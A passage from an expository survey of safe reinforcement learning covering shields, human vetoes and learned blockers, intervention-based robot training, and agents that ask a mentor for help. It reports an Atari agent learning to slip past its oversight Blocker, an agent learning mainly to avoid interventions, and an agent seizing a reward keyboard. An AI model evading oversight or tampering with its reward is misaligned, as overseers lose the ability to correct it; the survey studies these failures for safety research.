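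A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement. It blocks both actions known to be dangerous and safe ones the agent has not tried often enough, and blocked actions produce no new data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random steps to actions the shield permitted, agents in two of the five tasks failed to find better routes.

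The method reduces the number of violations during learning but cannot rule them out. Random exploration therefore remains dangerous wherever a single mistake would be catastrophic, no matter how good the shield is.

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each 100 times. In most tasks, the updated shields allowed about as many violations as a shield built from the true probabilities. The benefit was clearest in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The final policy crashed in 99% of episodes without a shield, compared with about 4% with the standard version of the updated shield.

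Using the worst plausible probabilities did not always produce a safer policy. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the shield had better data about that route than about any other. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed. A shield that used the best plausible probabilities let the agent explore more widely. More frequent updates did not reliably help either. With the shield rebuilt every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the final policy's rate of unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task but fell from 8.2% to 0% near the gravity well.

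The shields also differed in how many steps ahead they checked. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger may come much later.

| Steps checked | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
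| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, checking 75 steps ahead was no safer than checking 6, because the agent had already chosen its road by the time the danger came within range. A designer who saw no change might wrongly conclude that looking further ahead was pointless. Near the gravity well, each increase in the number of steps made the agent safer but reduced its reward. A shield cannot look ahead forever, because an event with even a tiny chance at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, and the shield would again block nearly everything.

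### What happens when the shield comes off

A designer may want to remove the shield after training because it is too cautious or too slow to run. Alshiekh and colleagues warn against this. An agent that receives the ordinary reward when the shield replaces its action has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. Penalizing the agent instead does not guarantee that its final policy will avoid them.

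Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents perform when their shield is removed after training, using a two-player version of the game *Snake*. They trained one agent without a shield, one with an ordinary shield, and two with shields that also gave a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. In the version that rewarded risky play, each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870 and the agent trained with the ordinary shield won 698. The penalties helped, but those two agents won 776 and 741, still fewer than the agent trained without a shield. The agents trained with shields also caused more collisions in these games. With a shield in place, all four won between 906 and 925 games.

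An agent with an ordinary shield never crashes in training, so it never experiences what makes crashing bad. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalties may not fully replace this experience because they come too early. The shield penalises a turn that might lead to a collision several moves later, and the agent may struggle to connect the penalty with the danger. The delivery robot might learn that it loses points for moving forward in a certain spot without learning anything about edges.

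Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, had more success. Their agents had to reach goals, collect rocks or avoid other robots in six simulated tasks, without seeing the full state of the environment. Some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then without it. For others, the shield acted on a gradually shrinking share of decisions after that point. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, with 5,000 episodes of training in each.

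| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Here even the agents that suddenly lost their shield were safer than those that never had one, the opposite of the result in *Snake*. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was gone, so they could discover which actions it had been blocking. The *Snake* policies did no learning without the shield before they were tested.

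The tasks also differed in how well an agent could learn without a shield. In *Snake*, the unshielded agent became good at the game. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, rewards were rare, and an agent acting at random often crashed before finding any. In one maze, it lasted about 12 steps on average before crashing, while a random agent with a shield reached the goal after about 47. The shield therefore let agents learn successful behavior that they could keep after it was removed. The two studies also used different learning algorithms, and neither tested these explanations separately.

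Gradual removal probably worked best because the agent experienced the consequences of its mistakes a few at a time, while the shield still prevented most of them. The agent learned to do without the shield partly through the 27 violations it committed during learning. A robot cannot learn that way if its first fall destroys it, so the designer has to keep the shield on or remove it only in a simulator.

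### Building the model

Until recently, using a shield also required a lot of programming. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced tempestpy, a tool that adds shields to environments built with Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a limit on risk, such as a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The tool calculates the risk of each action in each state and can act as a pre-shield or a post-shield.

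In one demonstration, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With the shield's limit set at 1% or 0.1%, it learned quickly and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

For this kind of grid world, the tool generates the model from the program that defines the environment, so the two match exactly. For other environments, the user has to write the model in a specialised language. The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states, which can introduce more mistakes. If it labels a wet floor as dry, the shield will look up the wrong risk even if its model is correct. The tool currently handles only small numbers of states, though Pranger and Könighofer plan to extend it.

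The software for computing a shield has become easier to use, but someone still has to know how the environment works. Few people could list every way a delivery robot might have an accident in a busy building. Many could still recognise a dangerous move when they saw one, so a designer can instead train a blocker on their decisions.

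## Human vetoes during training

Training such a blocker starts with a person who watches the agent and vetoes dangerous actions before they take effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested how well these vetoes protect an agent that learns by trial and error, and whether a program can learn to take over from the person.

### From a watching person to an automatic blocker

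The scheme works as follows:

1. At each step, the person sees the current state and the action the agent proposes.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
3. A computer records every state and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker learns from these records to predict the person's decisions.
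4. Once the Blocker performs well on records held back from its training, it replaces the person and stays on permanently.

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the person finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The person should block the delivery robot from going over the edge of the stairs but let it dawdle in a corridor, because it has to make ordinary mistakes to learn.

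The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. A low threshold blocks many safe actions but lets few unsafe ones through. The researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

### Three Atari games

Losing an Atari game harms no one, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. Two of them watched the agents play for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down to give them time to react. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

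| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| *Space Invaders* | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| *Road Runner* | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

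Penalties alone did not prevent catastrophes. After the period of human oversight, some agents received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked the actions that caused them. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, these agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in an episode.

In *Pong*, agents probably kept attempting catastrophic moves because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its top-rated action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs its Blocker permanently.

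The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But that zone is easy to recognise, because it depends only on the paddle's position.

### How an agent got past its Blocker

In *Road Runner*, the player controls a bird that collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. Learning agents often discover that dying at a certain moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. This position looked unlike the rest of the game, and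 the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found that they had mislabelled some. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. The experiment does not show how much of the original failure came from wrong labels and how much from the unfamiliar position.

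This failure shows why an average error rate can make a veto look safer than it is. The reviewer in the first section approved 10% of traps, whichever ones the agent proposed. Suppose the agent learns which traps the reviewer misses and proposes no others. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer still approves 855 of the 950 safe actions, but now approves all 50 traps. The chance that an approved action is a trap rises from 0.6% to 5.5%, and its expected value falls from about +4 to −46, which is slightly worse than having no reviewer.

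The *Road Runner* agent got past its Blocker without needing to understand it. The agent tried many actions at random, and reward reinforced the ones that got through. A short test would have missed the problem, because the Blocker worked well for most of the first 16 million frames.

### The cost of training a blocker

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as:

C = t × ρ × N

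Here t is the time needed to judge one action, ρ is the ratio of all proposals to catastrophic ones, and N is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The total judging time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because an untrained agent often tries the forbidden move. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 days at eight hours a day.

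A person therefore has to supervise a safer agent for longer to train a blocker. If a reckless agent made one catastrophic proposal in ten, collecting the examples would take only 16 minutes, but the person would have to stop a catastrophe every eight seconds on average, without missing any. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in a simulator to seek out catastrophes, which avoids this danger if the simulator is realistic enough.

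Checking the Blocker can take longer than training it. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one catastrophe in 1,000, someone would have to test it on about 3,000 catastrophic proposals and find no misses. In *Pong*, seeing that many would take about 111 hours of watching the beginner, but more than seven years with the careful agent because it proposes catastrophic actions much less often.

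A person also has to watch for longer when the environment is more varied. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room where it could fall off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

### Harm that no single action causes

The Atari experiments used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can still avoid by changing its action just before they happen. For example, the *Pong* paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point in *Pong* is often not locally avoidable, because the agent may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. A person can prevent locally avoidable catastrophes without being good at the game, if they can see the danger coming and know one action that prevents it.

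People may have less time to react when overseeing a real robot, because no one can slow down a sliding robot the way Saunders and colleagues could slow down a game. At 1 metre per second on the polished floor described earlier, the delivery robot needs 50 cm to stop. If the person takes 0.8 seconds to judge an action, the robot travels another 80 cm, so the person must start judging while the robot is at least 1.3 metres from the stairs.

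Harm that builds up gradually is harder to veto because each step looks ordinary. Suppose a door sill loosens one of the robot's wheels slightly at each crossing, and after 500 crossings the wheel comes off beside the stairs. The person sees nothing worth blocking in any single crossing, so they label all the earlier ones as safe, and the Blocker learns to permit them. The Blocker also cannot count crossings, because it classifies each action from a single image. Cohen and colleagues had a similar concern about vetoes in complex environments. Someone who approves a software agent's commands one at a time faces the same difficulty.

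### Robots trained through takeovers

Robot researchers now often let people intervene during training, mainly to help the robot learn faster. In HIL-SERL, a 2025 system that several later studies use for comparison, an operator watches a robot arm practise and takes over the controls when it goes wrong. The robot learns from the operator's actions as well as its own. A takeover can last many steps, so it can both stop a mistake and show the robot how to do the task. HIL-SERL does not train a blocker, and the aim is a policy that works without the operator.

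*UniIntervene* (2026) concludes that the main problem with this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave their operators instructions that reflect the same priority. Operators complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they let it continue until time runs out. They step in early only after seeing the same severe mistake twice in the same place, and they demonstrate the whole task again after five failures in a row.

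This is acceptable because software limits keep the robot's hand within a small region, which measured 7 by 11 by 13 cm when the robot was learning to insert a USB connector. The region is a safe set, and it does more to license the exploration than the operator does.

Saunders and colleagues treat an action as safe if the operator doesn't block it. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, however, operators deliberately let severe mistakes through, so a blocker trained on their decisions would learn to permit those mistakes.

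Mobile robots share space with people, so they depend more on the operator. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a wheeled delivery robot trained to drive along a corridor while avoiding obstacles and people. Training took less than 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. In 20 trials of each skill, the robot avoided fixed obstacles 85% of the time and moving people 90% of the time, and it always stopped for a person who suddenly appeared. A robot trained by copying alone succeeded in 50%, 45% and 60% of trials, respectively.

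These results only partly measure safety, because getting stuck counted as a failure as well as colliding. Peng and colleagues do not report how many collisions happened during training, so the experiment is better evidence of fast learning than of safe exploration.

### Takeovers that come too late

Suppose a robot drifts off a path and its operator takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees, but not to avoid drifting. Zhu, Meger and Dudek studied this problem in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (October 2026). They found that delays arose naturally, sometimes because the person reacted slowly and sometimes because the person waited to see if the agent would recover.

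To isolate the effect of delay, they trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over. They used an automatic expert and varied the delay while keeping the amount of expert data the same. From low to high delay, average reward fell from 4,165 to 3,343, and the measure of early terminations, for which the paper gives no unit, rose from 2.14 to 6.69.

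In Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the person rates how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they could not prevent. The method then compares stretches of driving to find which are worse. Suppose one person takes over only once the accumulated error exceeds 3, and another once it exceeds 2. A stretch that ends in a takeover by the first person must contain more than 3 units of error, while a stretch with no takeover by the second must contain no more than 2, so the first stretch is worse. If the two tolerances were swapped, the comparison would not show which stretch was worse. From many such comparisons, the method learns which actions are likely to lead to a takeover and trains the agent to avoid them.

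Human experts supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks. The table shows how often each trained policy crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |

EIL, an earlier method, treats driving shortly before a takeover as bad and other driving without a takeover as good. Zhu and colleagues attribute its failure on the highway to this assumption, because when takeovers are late, EIL labels some bad driving as good. The EIL policy was also the fastest of those tested.

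This study does measure safety, but only in simulation and only after training, so it does not show how many crashes happened while the agents were learning. LfDI also depends on people knowing how late they were. With less accurate ratings, its failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%.

### Takeovers at inconsistent times

A person's timing can also vary when they see the same event again. For *GAINS* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators each watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the second operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

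A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 3.3 metres in 3.3 seconds. If the operator's earlier reaction would come 3 metres from the stairs, the later one would come after the robot fell. After the first viewing, the operators knew how each video ended, so their timing might vary even more with a live robot.

Such delays also make it hard to work out which action caused a takeover. Zhang and colleagues give a penalty of 1 to the step immediately before it. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes up to ten steps, which cover one second on its robot. At that rate, a mistake made 3.3 seconds before the takeover is 33 steps back, so neither method penalizes it directly. Reinforcement learning can carry the penalty further back, but with a discount factor of 0.97 per step, only about 37% of it remains after 33 steps. If the mistake happened just before the takeover, penalizing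 ten steps also discourages several good actions.

*GAINS* handles the uncertainty by estimating a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. Suppose one action has a 60% chance of earning 10 and a 40% chance of losing 1, while another always earns 5. The first has the higher average, 5.6, but its worst half of outcomes averages only 1.2, so an agent that compares the worst halves chooses the second.

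In a simulated task of arranging boxes, this method reached a 94% success rate, and the resulting policy had no safety violations. Violations included the robot leaving the permitted area, moving too fast or hitting itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cautious choice of actions, training produced 28 more violations on average. People chose when to intervene in these simulations, but a trained program supplied the corrective actions. On real robots, the researchers measured success, speed and the amount of human help, but not safety violations. Luo and colleagues report success rates of 92% to 100% on five real tasks, but they also give no count of unsafe events.

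An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a well-timed takeover. The theoretical analysis in *RLIF* (2023) gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step without an intervention. When Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open a cabinet using only intervention signals, as *RLIF* proposes, performance soon fell sharply because the robot had learned mainly to avoid interventions. Zhang's team prevented this by adding a reward for success and a penalty for safety violations. If the reward depends only on interventions, an agent earns as much for dangerous behavior its supervisor overlooks as for safe behavior, much like the agent in the corner of the *Road Runner* screen.

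### Takeovers by unskilled operators

An operator may step in at the right moment but correct the robot badly. Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the operator's behaviour where the operator acts consistently and gives it more freedom elsewhere. If an operator's movements vary ten times as much near a hook as when picking up an object, the robot may stray about ten times as far from the operator's average movement near the hook.

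Two operators each trained one robot with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, and the unskilled one needed 125. After about an hour of training, the SiLRI robots succeeded about 74% of the time. The HG-DAgger robots averaged 63%, but the lower end of the confidence range was 40%. Each operator did only one training run per method, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

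Across the wider set of tasks, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. Zhao and colleagues measured success, episode length and the amount of human help, but not safety. Their rule could be risky outside a small safe region, because people may also act inconsistently near a hazard such as a staircase, and the robot would then get the most freedom there.

A correction meant only to keep a robot safe may teach it less about the task. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn to move a sandbag. In one version, operators steered it back towards a good path, and in another, they only moved it away from unsafe areas. With the second kind of correction, SiLRI's final success rate fell from 66% to 30%. The success rate of the researchers' own method, which treats each takeover as evidence that the person's action was better than the robot's, fell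 from 68% to 52%. The researchers did not count unsafe events, so the experiment does not show whether the second kind of correction made training safer.

### Who still has to watch

Programs can now do much of the operator's work. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) adds two automatic helpers to HIL-SERL. One steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, and the other follows a programmed routine for the task. A scheduler learns when to use each helper and regularly lets the robot practise without them to measure how much it has improved.

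Across five real tasks, people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. The final success rate was also higher, at 89.67% instead of 83.67%. The helpers controlled many of the other steps, bringing the combined total for helpers and operators to 56%. Lin and colleagues did not report a separate measure of safety.

The 0.77% includes only the steps a person controlled and leaves out the time they spent watching. Most takeovers came early in training, when the robot could still enter unsafe states, and a person had to be ready to stop it. The person could safely look away only if the agent could recognise when it needed help and ask for it.

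## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent that asks its mentor for help at every step saves nobody any work, but asking only after an accident is too late. The agent needs a rule for judging, before it acts, whether it knows enough to act alone. Several researchers have proved that such rules can keep an agent about as safe as its mentor while it asks less and less often. Under some rules, the agent checks for disagreement among its own theories. Under others, it measures how far a situation is from any the mentor has already dealt with.

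### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst case among its most probable models of the world, so on its own it avoids anything new. Suppose the delivery robot can take a lift it knows well or a ramp it has never tried. It has three models of the ramp and values each route on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Belief | Value of the ramp | Value of the lift |
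|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp is firm | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The ramp is slippery | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The ramp is blocked | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The robot plans for a set of models whose combined share of its belief must exceed a threshold, β. If β is 0.95, the set has to include both the firm-ramp and slippery-ramp models, which add up to 0.96. The ramp's worst case is then 0.1 and the lift's is 0.5, so the robot takes the lift. If β is 0.6, the firm-ramp model is enough by itself, and the robot takes the ramp despite a 30% chance that it is slippery or blocked. An agent that averaged over all three models would also take the ramp, whose average is 0.66.

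The more cautious robot would never discover the ramp, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand over individual steps to a mentor. At each step, the robot draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

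Suppose the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to prefer the ramp or the lift, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The robot asks the mentor only if it draws a firm ramp and a mentor who prefers ramps (probability 0.35) and the margin is below 0.4 (probability 0.2). It therefore asks at about 7% of steps.

Now suppose the mentor takes the ramp, the one risk the robot could not justify, and arrives safely. A safe arrival had a probability of 0.9 if the ramp was firm and 0.1 otherwise, so the robot's belief that the ramp is firm rises to 0.63/0.66, or 95.5%. That exceeds β without any contribution from the other models, so the robot will now use the ramp by itself.

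Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, then in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter do not show how long this takes.

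### Leaving the first time to the mentor

Their safety theorem puts a number on the pessimist's reluctance to do anything unprecedented. For any event it covers, the probability that the agent itself ever makes it happen for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the proof's imaginary twin of the real world, which stops giving reward once the event happens. While the twin's probability is above 1 − β, the agent has to include it among the models it plans for, and causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else or ask the mentor.

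A useful limit may require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and β is 0.95, the formula gives a limit of 50,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at first, which raises the agent's belief in the true world and its twins together.

They also argue, more tentatively, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose a supervisor types the robot's reward on a keyboard. The robot may consider two models, one in which reward is whatever someone types and another in which reward depends on the supervisor being satisfied. An ordinary agent has a reason to seize the keyboard and see what happens. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects little reward from seizing it, because the supervisor would not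 be satisfied and the second model would then predict low reward.

Nobody can run this agent with a realistic set of models, because it would have to update its belief in every model and plan against the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter say this is feasible only for very simple sets.

A related agent only imitates the mentor and does not pursue reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this agent, the pessimistic imitator described earlier, which asks for help when its models of the mentor disagree. Cohen and colleagues later explained that an ordinary imitator avoids what it knows the mentor would never do, while this one avoids whatever the mentor might never do. The 2021 paper proves that events that would be unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, even if nobody ever resets the environment, and that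 the imitator asks for help less often over time.

Cohen and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves for good once the evidence is 100 to 1 that the recommender is ignoring their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the travel agent, including the true one, as the theorem requires. Over 32,768 steps it asked the agent an average of about 487 questions, and in 20 runs no client left. Because most steps involved no client, this was one question for every 25 recommendations.

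### Kosoy's delegative learning

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) observes that if a person can do a task, the knowledge needed to avoid its traps already exists. A trap is a state after which the agent permanently loses a fixed share of its reward. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to give to the agent. Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to a mentor, who acts in its place while the agent observes the action.

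The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both an environment and how the mentor behaves in it. The agent then works in short intervals:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, it delegates.
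3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability has become very small.

This solves the Heaven or Hell problem with one question. Suppose the robot faces two unmarked doors, and its only hypotheses are "the ramp is on the left and the mentor goes left" and "the ramp is on the right and the mentor goes right". It draws the left-hand hypothesis and plans to go left. The mentor would never go left under the other hypothesis, so the robot delegates to the mentor. The mentor goes left, which rules out the right-hand hypothesis, and the robot can choose correctly from then on.

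In every state, the mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take the best long-term action with a probability above some ε. A mentor who takes the best action only 1% of the time is good enough, although the agent will then need more help. The agent's regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up far better than its mentor.

If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations about tenfold, so the average loss per step falls. But the designer must fix the planning horizon in advance. The regret bound also grows with at least the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so 100 times as many hypotheses make it at least 1,000 times weaker. Finally, the proof requires a finite number of states, but a robot in a real building never sees exactly the same state twice,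 so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answer about one state to another.

### Borrowing answers from similar situations

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues replaced the list of hypotheses with an assumption about similarity. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the current step if the agent takes action a in situation x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Let m(x) be what the mentor would do in x. Their assumption, local generalization, is that for any two situations x and x′,

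|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The left side is the difference in risk between doing what the mentor would do in the current situation and copying what the mentor did in an earlier one. Suppose L is 1 and the robot measures floor wetness on a scale from 0 to 1. If the mentor chose a speed for a wetness of 0.30 and the robot uses that speed at 0.32, copying the mentor adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk.

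The scale does not have to be physical. A follow-up paper by the same group gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of similarity has to place these two spots far apart.

The chance of getting through a whole run is the product of the chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as runs get longer, whereas the usual goal in learning theory is only for the average loss per step to approach zero. The agent must achieve this by learning only from the mentor's answers. It never observes μ, since nobody can see how close a step came to disaster.

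### Why asking rarely usually fails

Local generalization is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This is true even if the agent is told in advance the value of L and every situation it will face.

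The proof divides the range of situations into many narrow bands. Suppose the robot will cross a million floors, with wetness spread evenly from 0 to 1, and there are 10,000 bands. In each band, one of two speeds is perfectly safe, and the robot can't infer which one from what it learns in other bands. The wrong speed is harmless at the edges of a band and riskiest in the middle, where the risk is 0.005%. This setup satisfies local generalization with L = 1.

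If the robot asks 1,000 questions, it learns about at most 1,000 bands and has to guess in the other 9,000. It then chooses the wrong speed on about 450,000 floors. Each wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025%, but together they leave the robot with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

With a million bands, each mistake would be a hundred times less dangerous, and the robot would have about an 88% chance of surviving. The construction works when there are far more bands than questions but far fewer bands than steps. Such a number always exists if questions are rare enough.

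### When the mentor's rule is simple enough

The mentor in this example follows 10,000 unrelated rules. Suppose they follow one rule instead, and drive slowly whenever wetness is above some cut-off. If they drive slowly at 0.4, the robot can infer that they would also drive slowly at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

One measure of this simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which a class of policies can produce every possible combination of answers. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off makes the mentor drive slowly on the drier of two floors and fast on the wetter one. The banded rules have a VC dimension of 10,000.

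A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations do not cluster too tightly. Without that condition, an adversary could keep choosing floors between the wettest one answered "fast" and the driest one answered "slow", and the robot would have to keep guessing. Plaut and colleagues also allow an adversary to choose the situations if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner.

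In either case, their algorithm makes the agent's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as runs get longer. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. It gives each policy in a representative sample a weight, occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and lowers the weight of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's. At each step it picks a policy according to these weights. Before following it, the agent looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the action this policy would take now. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help again.

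The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. If the agent makes 200 mistakes and each adds at most 0.01% to the risk, the total added risk is at most 2%.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for less and less help. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. Their proof uses three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

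Suppose a run lasts 100 million steps, L is 1, situations vary along a single scale from 0 to 1, and there are two actions. An ordinary learning algorithm that receives the mentor's answer after every step makes at most 5 mistakes, however long it runs.

1. **Fewer answers.** The agent asks at random on about 1 million steps and runs the ordinary algorithm on those steps' answers. Asking on 1% of steps can multiply the expected number of mistakes by 100, to 500.
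2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** The agent follows this algorithm in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. If "familiar" means within 0.0001 of an earlier question with the same answer, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, and 500 mistakes add at most 0.05.
3. **Earning reward.** The same agent, without any changes, loses at most about 0.05 of reward per step compared with the mentor. That is 5 million out of a possible 100 million.

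The distance check adds roughly 10,000 questions per action, because by then the familiar points cover the whole scale. The agent therefore asks the mentor on about 1% of steps.

The third reduction is surprising because an agent can be safe and still earn nothing. The reduction works because the agent never observes μ, so the guarantee covers every version of μ that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore treat reaching worse states than the mentor's as the catastrophe. The agent's reward can fall short because it reaches worse states or takes worse actions in them, and the guarantee limits both.

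Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a very large number of questions when situations differ in many ways. Ignoring constants, halving the rate of asking requires a run 16 times as long if situations vary along one scale, but about 4 million times as long if they vary along ten. They suggest that a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions.

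A mentor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut point out that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical, and that an agent may have to behave safely until help arrives. Their agent abstains in unfamiliar situations. They prove that if losses grow with unfamiliarity and very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that tries its existing policy first can have an infinite expected loss from that single attempt.

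### Whether agents notice what is unfamiliar

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly. Experiments suggest that this is a demanding assumption.

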